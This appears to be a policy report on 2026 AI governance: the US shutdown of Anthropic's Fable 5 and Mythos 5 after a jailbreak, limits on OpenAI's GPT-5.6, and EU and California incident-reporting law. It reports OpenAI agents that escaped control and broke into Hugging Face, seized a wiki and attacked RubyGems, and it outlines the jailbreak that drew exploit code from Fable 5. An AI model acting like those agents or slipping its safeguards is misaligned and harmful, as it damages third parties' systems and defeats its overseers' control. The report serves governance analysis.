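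A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government and UK AISI helped test the safeguards beforehand. Officials still seem to have expected more from the company. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear that the release would be the first test of the new order.

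Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the White House learned of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else. Officials encouraged Jassy to tell Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

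Accounts of 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic got. An official said the government spent hours in talks early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes and no details of the threat in a call at 1 p.m. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), apparently a repost of a Politico article, reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent called this a "bad decision". The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

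### What the jailbreak proved

Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

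The government also had evidence but has not published it. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". An American official also said the government ran its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Without those results, outsiders can't check the government's technical claims. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but Moussouris was not alone in supporting its account. Axios reports that cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness.

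Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, it doesn't fully answer the government's worry. Anthropic focused on how little the technique had extracted. But Fable 5 is safe for the public only as long as its safeguards hold, because the model behind them has the hacking skills of Mythos 5. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily jailbreak those safeguards, the risk could be large enough to prompt government intervention if it came from any other technology. Amazon had got past one of the safeguards within two days of release, and officials could reasonably fear that a method which worked on an easy task would soon work on a harder one. They could also reverse a mistaken shutdown, but perhaps not the effects of mistakenly leaving the model up.

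Anthropic replied that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique had unblocked only requests within that margin. Testers could check this by trying the technique on increasingly dangerous tasks and seeing where the safeguards stopped it. Anthropic later said that the technique exposed no abilities specific to Mythos. Nobody has shown publicly that officials had results from such a test, for or against Anthropic's claim, when they acted.

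The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

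This dispute would help to explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, since doubts about who the partners were would be a reason to take the model away from them. A way around Fable 5's safeguards was not a new reason to do so, because Anthropic had deliberately given the partners a version with fewer safeguards.

### Export law as a way to recall a model

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. It can privately tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that certain transactions need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, so the letter to Anthropic applied even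 to its foreign staff.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

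Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown, however, accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

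The letter was also poorly matched to the danger, since an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 without breaking its terms. Officials wanted to take the models offline, not sort users by nationality. When Amodei realised the letter would have this effect and called Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios. The government had no law written for recalling an AI model, so it used the closest one available.

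### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its release. On 24 June, Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to limit the release to Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

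OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a less alarming model. Its strongest version, Sol, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in tests it could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI rated its cyber ability "High", one level below "Critical". In UK AISI's later tests, Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, which is consistent with OpenAI's findings. These results suggest that "Mythos-like" was a loose description, though they don't make the request unreasonable, since many hospitals and small businesses are not well defended.

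OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Whether OpenAI had a choice is still disputed. After the company got what a source called a green light in July, a White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. No public document shows that the government ordered OpenAI to do anything. But the request came less than two weeks after the same administration had shut down a rival's best models. One person familiar with the Anthropic letter had predicted that, as a result, companies "will not screw with the White House," and OpenAI is unlikely to have ignored the shutdown.

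### Why the limits ended

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but the first round of talks ended two days later without agreement. The company believed it had already fixed the problem. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and asked for more, according to the American official who spoke to Axios.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. At a 1% failure rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

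On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, citing significant progress, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The German broadcaster DW reports that his letter also mentioned promises from Anthropic, including one to proactively detect and address security risks.

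Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this resembles the voluntary review in the June order, but Anthropic was negotiating while its best products were under an export ban.

It isn't clear how weak the government thought the original safeguards were. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with a shutdown, though safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still too weak for a model this capable.

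The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted until its general release on 9 July. In the meantime, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

### Who decided, and on what threshold

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Letter with civil and criminal penalties | Request |
| Who acted | Lutnick, at Trump's direction, after Bessent and Cairncross had pressed the company | Two White House offices, with Lutnick checking that other agencies approved |
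| Stated reason | A jailbreak of a "Mythos-level" model | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Ways to object | Talks, or a lawsuit | Talks |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

In both cases, the threshold was defined by comparison with another product. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and that other models did not surpass that level. But in UK AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, had matched the early version of Mythos Preview on the simulated company attack. A developer could not have told from the official's remark whether its next model would have to go through the administration.

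Neither company could appeal to anyone except the officials who had made the decision. A court could in principle have overturned the letter, but few lawsuits finish in 18 days. Anthropic objected to the lack of a process set out in law, but did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

The government had more choices than leaving Fable 5 alone or shutting down both models, and it used some of them within the month.

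| Measure | Who keeps access | What happened in June |
|---|---|---|
| Set a deadline for a fix | Everyone | Officials allowed 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account |
| Block more kinds of cyber request | Everyone, with fewer functions | Anthropic did this before the relaunch |
| Withdraw only the public model | Approved defenders | In effect from 26 June |
| Release in stages | Selected customers at first | OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 |
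| Withdraw everything | Nobody | In effect from 12 June |

The third measure would have dealt with the jailbreak on the first evening without taking Mythos 5 away from the people using it to repair software. Officials could have asked Anthropic to remove any partners they distrusted.

Other options take longer to arrange. A month before the shutdown, *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposed using the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind Biden's reporting rule. One section lets the president make voluntary agreements with companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. AI developers could use it to agree in advance on the conditions under which none of them would release a model. Another section lets the government survey industry, so it could ask developers every quarter what their best models can do, including models they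 use only internally.

### Overreaction and helplessness

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that a lack of government capacity leads to two opposite failures, needless crackdowns and helplessness against dangers that a crackdown can't stop. They add that improvised decisions tend to rest on thin evidence and whatever officials happen to notice, which they call "governance by streetlight".

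The June restrictions fit the streetlight effect, the tendency to look only where looking is easiest, very well. Jassy told Bessent on a call that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him, but the letter covered only the developer whose jailbreak he had described. If he had not been on that call, Fable 5 might have remained available.

The argument about capacity fits these events less well. The NSA could check Amazon's findings within about a day. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and the government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. After the shutdown, specialists from several agencies reviewed the safeguards in detail. So the government had people who could assess models, at least one at a time, but it brought many of them in after making the decision.

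Better tests would have helped somewhat. Anthropic had compared the model with others by that evening, so a same-day comparison was possible. But officials were unmoved when the company told them that other models could do the same thing. They might have given more weight to the same finding from CAISI, which had no financial stake in the outcome. Even then, they would have needed to agree on whether the comparison mattered, or whether any hole in the safeguards of such a powerful model was enough to justify restrictions. No rule settled that question, so a better test alone probably would not have changed the decision, though a procedure for using the result might have.

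The best evidence for the other failure, helplessness, comes from Anthropic's results. One of the models that reproduced the exploit was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If that ability had been dangerous, a letter from Lutnick could not have removed it.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins also point out that Mythos was a relatively easy case. Software companies can patch a flaw in weeks, but developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer. If a future model helped people make pathogens, a three-week shutdown would help very little unless the government had started on those defences years before.

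The shutdown may also discourage companies from warning the government. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has far more to lose by calling the Treasury than Amazon did, so it may keep quiet.

### What a prepared response would contain

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The third resembles the Fable 5 case, except that the Fable 5 case involved hacking. The paper draws on counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where people have to prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come.

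A reporting channel is the simplest measure to set up. Amazon's warning reached the treasury secretary through its chief executive's meetings, and a university researcher with the same finding would probably not have had that access. Anthropic now has a public programme for reporting jailbreaks and is creating a team to monitor its main channels around the clock. A government channel should send each finding to people who can reproduce it, such as those at CAISI, before the finding goes to the cabinet.

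Agreed thresholds are harder. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each one on four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. But it was a simple request that many users might make, so it could score high on the last. Somebody therefore has to decide how to combine the scores. It would make sense to look first at what the jailbreak adds, because even a widely known jailbreak does little harm if it gives users nothing new. Developers have an interest in a lenient scale, so the government should set the point at which it will act.

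The plan should also name one official who can restrict a model in the first hours and another who reviews the decision. A restriction could lapse after, say, three days unless the first official renewed it with written reasons. Under such a rule, the government could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to explain by 15 June why Mythos 5 was included.

Governments have adopted parts of such plans, mostly for ordinary cyber attacks. In 2024, CISA ran two tabletop exercises in which officials and companies talked through a security incident involving an AI system. In January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. Trump's AI Action Plan told agencies to add AI to their incident-response procedures. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a newer CISA programme, CI Fortify, which prepares operators of critical infrastructure for destructive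 attacks. CISA has also urged these operators to plan for running their systems offline, which would be useful no matter which model or person was behind an attack.

CISA's 2024 exercises covered responding to an incident, but not deciding whether to withdraw a model. The officials responsible for that decision could rehearse it with a hypothetical jailbreak and a few engineers from the developers, without a classified benchmark. In such an exercise, the engineers could have told Lutnick's staff within the first hour that a ban on foreign users would shut the model off for everyone, including the Americans using it to find and fix flaws.

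## Legal duties to warn the authorities in the European Union and California

In 2026 American officials usually relied on developers to tell them about new models voluntarily, because Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rule. The European Union and California now legally require developers to tell the authorities about their strongest models, or about accidents involving them. The European law also lets officials demand a model for testing, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI can do.

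### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates many uses of AI, and its strictest rules for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models are at least as capable as the most advanced models, so misuse or a failure could cause harm across the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

Under Article 51 in the European Commission's current text, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's rule. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. *Recital 112* of the Act's explanatory notes, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the deadline is early because companies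 allocate computing power well before they train a model, so they know roughly how much it will use.

Suppose a company decides on 1 January to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and plans to release it on 1 July. The company must notify the Commission by 15 January, 167 days before release. The standing team in the earlier illustration needed 70 days to build and run a new test, so it would have plenty of time if it also got a copy of the model.

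The notice contains little about danger. A developer only has to supply information showing that its model meets the condition, which may be little more than a figure for computation. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open-source models must also notify the authorities. The American framework of August 2026 reportedly excludes open-weight models.

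### When the rules took effect

In 2026 the EU postponed parts of the Act through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in employment, moved to December 2027 and August 2028. The dates for the rules on models with systemic risk did not change.

| Date | What changed for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties began |
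| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to enforce them |
| 10 August 2026 | Detailed rules on access to models came into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

For a year, therefore, developers had a legal duty to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not fine them for ignoring it.

### Assessments, forecasts and incident reports

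The main duties of a developer of a model with systemic risk are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The risks include those from developing a model as well as from selling or using it, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, so the duty to assess and reduce them can cover damage during testing.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or by other adequate means. OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused to.

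The code asks signatories to divide each systemic risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and to estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must state their assumptions. This is the most direct warning that the law provides to governments. But its reliability depends on the company's foresight, and Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws may have surprised even Anthropic.

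The code also addresses abilities that tests miss. Testers must put as much effort into eliciting a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and they must guard against models that deliberately underperform. They must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment.

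The margin is sensible but hard to quantify. A company might decide that a score of 50% on a hacking test is unacceptable and treat any model above 30% as if it had reached 50%. That margin of 20 percentage points would have covered less than a third of the 66 points that GPT-4 Turbo gained from better supporting software.

The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

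- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Companies also have to decide who is responsible for each risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. With these roles assigned, officials should at least know whom to call in an emergency.

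### From an information request to a recall

The AI Office's powers form a rough sequence, although it does not have to use every step.

1. It requests documents and information from the developer.
2. It can hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's tests and safeguards.
3. It can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it.
4. The Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

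The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can also impose fines for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the AI Office to evaluate a model by sending it a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel may do so if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), and must set out the facts and reasons. Article 92 also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model without an alert, after consulting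 a board of national representatives, when a company's answers are insufficient or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, at every level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logging so that the company doesn't learn the test questions. UK AISI asks for similar conditions but depends on companies to agree.

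The Commission sets the deadline for a developer to provide access in each decision, since the regulation does not specify one. The speed of the process will therefore depend on the deadlines the Commission chooses. It must also consider whether outside experts have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

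In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. This power might not cover a developer that followed every rule but was still surprised by what its model can do. The Commission could instead use Article 93, which lets it request a restriction or recall wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". Unlike the clause on reducing risks, the clause on recalls does not require an evaluation first.

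### Does a computing threshold catch later gains?

Besides pretraining, the threshold counts the computation that a developer spends on improving a model before deployment, such as by generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. By the same logic, it should include reinforcement learning, which produced much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. It does not include improvements after deployment, when users find better prompts, attach new tools or pay for more computing time per task.

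Models usually enter the systemic-risk group by crossing the threshold, but the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, including its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that a model below the threshold might pose a systemic risk because of "scaffolding", the supporting software that turns a model into an agent. A Commission FAQ adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

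This reply is legally sound, but designation comes too late to serve as a warning, because the Commission can designate a model only after someone has noticed its abilities. According to the same recital, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market.

The question matters less than it seems for the largest developers, because their leading models are far above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and stay in the group when users discover new capabilities. The AI Office still has to learn which of the many models it oversees has become dangerous, and it can't determine that from a count of operations.

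The bigger gap probably concerns biological models. Both routes apply only to general-purpose models, which the Commission's guidelines identify partly by whether they can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that produces only DNA sequences would probably not qualify, however dangerous it was. Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold for such models.

### 156 days to get Mythos

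Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, almost four months before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to take effect. ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that officials held several meetings with the company about what the model could do. They could not test the model, which UK AISI had already tested.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once the office's powers began.

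At the end of May, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. Eleven days later, the US Commerce Department restricted the newest models. On 1 July, the day after the US government lifted the restrictions, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

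A spokesperson said on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. This was 156 days after the April announcement and 39 days after the Commission's powers took effect. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that ENISA got OpenAI's model within about a week of its release. By then Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations.

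It is unclear how much the new powers helped. Two months before they began, Anthropic had already agreed to give access, and the Commission has not said whether pressure made a difference. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which version ENISA received or with what safeguards.

The Commission might have struggled to demand access to the model in April even if its powers had been in force. The Act covers models on the EU market and AI systems whose output people use in the EU. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* finds it unclear whether that includes a model that is unavailable to Europeans but used from elsewhere to attack European systems. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained in June that the EU had to ask permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking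 ability in-house.

### Incidents in the summer of 2026

The duty to report incidents got its first serious test from OpenAI's runaway agents.

| Incident | When it happened | How the Commission learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | July | From a company blog post, according to a leading member of the European Parliament |
| Agents took over a small German-language wiki as a message board | May | OpenAI filed a report, on a date the Commission would not give |
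| Agents attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software | May | OpenAI had filed no formal report when Euractiv asked |

Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, made the complaint about the blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

OpenAI publicly confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, about four months after it happened. The Act requires companies to report "without undue delay", and Cornelißen relays a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Still, it is hard to say that OpenAI missed a deadline, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, found that the code's deadlines did not cover this kind of event. Nobody died, and a takeover of an obscure wiki does not disrupt critical infrastructure.

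The RubyGems case raises the same difficulty. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This seriously weakens early warning, because a near miss that does little damage can be the best evidence of a new ability. If OpenAI had reported the agents' behaviour in May, officials would have had about two months to ask questions before the Hugging Face break-in.

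The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 developers, most of which were not already in informal contact with it. By mid-October it had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

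In September a Commission spokesperson had reminded companies that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The threat means little for open-weight models. European rules can bind DeepSeek's representative, as CEPS points out, but they don't stop people from copying model weights that have already been released.

### Thirty-six people

The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. Not all of them can be testers, because the team also has to read documents, handle complaints and prepare legal decisions for more than 30 companies. UK AISI has a much larger technical staff and does no enforcement.

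In 2025 the office advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical assistance with AI safety, including evaluating agents. The money covers several years but is a small fraction of UK AISI's budget for a single year. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which is cheap and could reveal things that no test would find.

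The EU's AI Office can demand a model's weights but would struggle to examine several models at once, while UK AISI has the staff but needs an invitation to examine a model. ENISA's technical staff can do some of the AI Office's cyber work. Chemical and biological tests are harder to arrange because they may require secrets held by national governments.

### Reports to California's emergency office

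California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of these duties took effect in January 2026.

Under the law as Newsom signed it, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event as critical:

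- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, causing death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

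Large developers also have to send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. This requirement addresses damage that models do before release more directly than the American 30-day review does. A company that filed at the end of June 2026 could have told California before the July break-in about agents that had been misbehaving since early May, but only if it had noticed the behaviour, connected it with a catastrophic risk and included it in the summary.

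*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the break-in fell outside the reporting duty. OpenAI's loss of control over its models did not meet the law's definitions because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Wiener called the narrower law a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the hack.

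Outsiders can't yet tell what companies have reported, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests and the emergency office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The public dispute so far concerns what companies publish themselves. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a possible violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for OpenAI.

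| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Notice of a planned model | Within two weeks | None |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Risks from internal use | Part of the developer's risk assessment | Regular summaries to the state |
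| Power to demand a model | Yes | No |
| Power to restrict a model | Yes | No |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar laws already passed in New York and Illinois, all of which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. That deadline is 12 days shorter than California's ordinary one, but it applies only to accidents that meet the law's definition of a safety incident.

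## The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the US government first, although no federal rule required it. In their joint statement, published on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), they explained that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

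Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to prove who sent it. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto lists bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks and electrical grids among the things cryptography protects. Programmers could patch the software flaws that Mythos Preview found, one program at a time, but when the weakness is in the mathematics, everyone who relies on the affected method has to replace it.

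### How the news came out

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate research on newer, "post-quantum" cryptography |
| 2 December | The NSA urges operators of sensitive US networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster |
| 3 December | Britain's NCSC confirms a new discovery affecting methods in current use |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement |
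| 7 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on AI code-breaking research |

The public first heard of the discoveries from the NSA. In a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. It added that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster switch.

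Many readers could not tell whether the warning was about the research Anthropic had published two days earlier. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said on 3 December that it was not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned other algorithms. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said the public should not worry about their bank accounts.

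The companies are withholding the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

It is therefore hard to say how much notice the government had. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, which carries the Reuters report, cites a source who said Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research in October. Reuters' sources said the NSA had requested the pause. If the discovery prompted the request, the agency had known for at least a month by 2 December. But the NSA may have had other reasons, because Anthropic had been publishing attacks on cryptographic methods since July.

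### What "broken" could mean

Outsiders have looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software. It suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also concluded that the attack works on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would pose little threat without a large quantum computer to run it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports security writer Bruce Schneier's claim that a reliable source had described one such curve, P-256, as broken. Matthew Prince,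 the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed by people who knew the details, and advised everyone to assume that the problem affects both elliptic curves and RSA, the two main families of older methods.

This is not confirmation. None of the listed methods is approved for national security systems, so the NSA had reason to want them gone anyway. Prince may just have been giving cautious advice.

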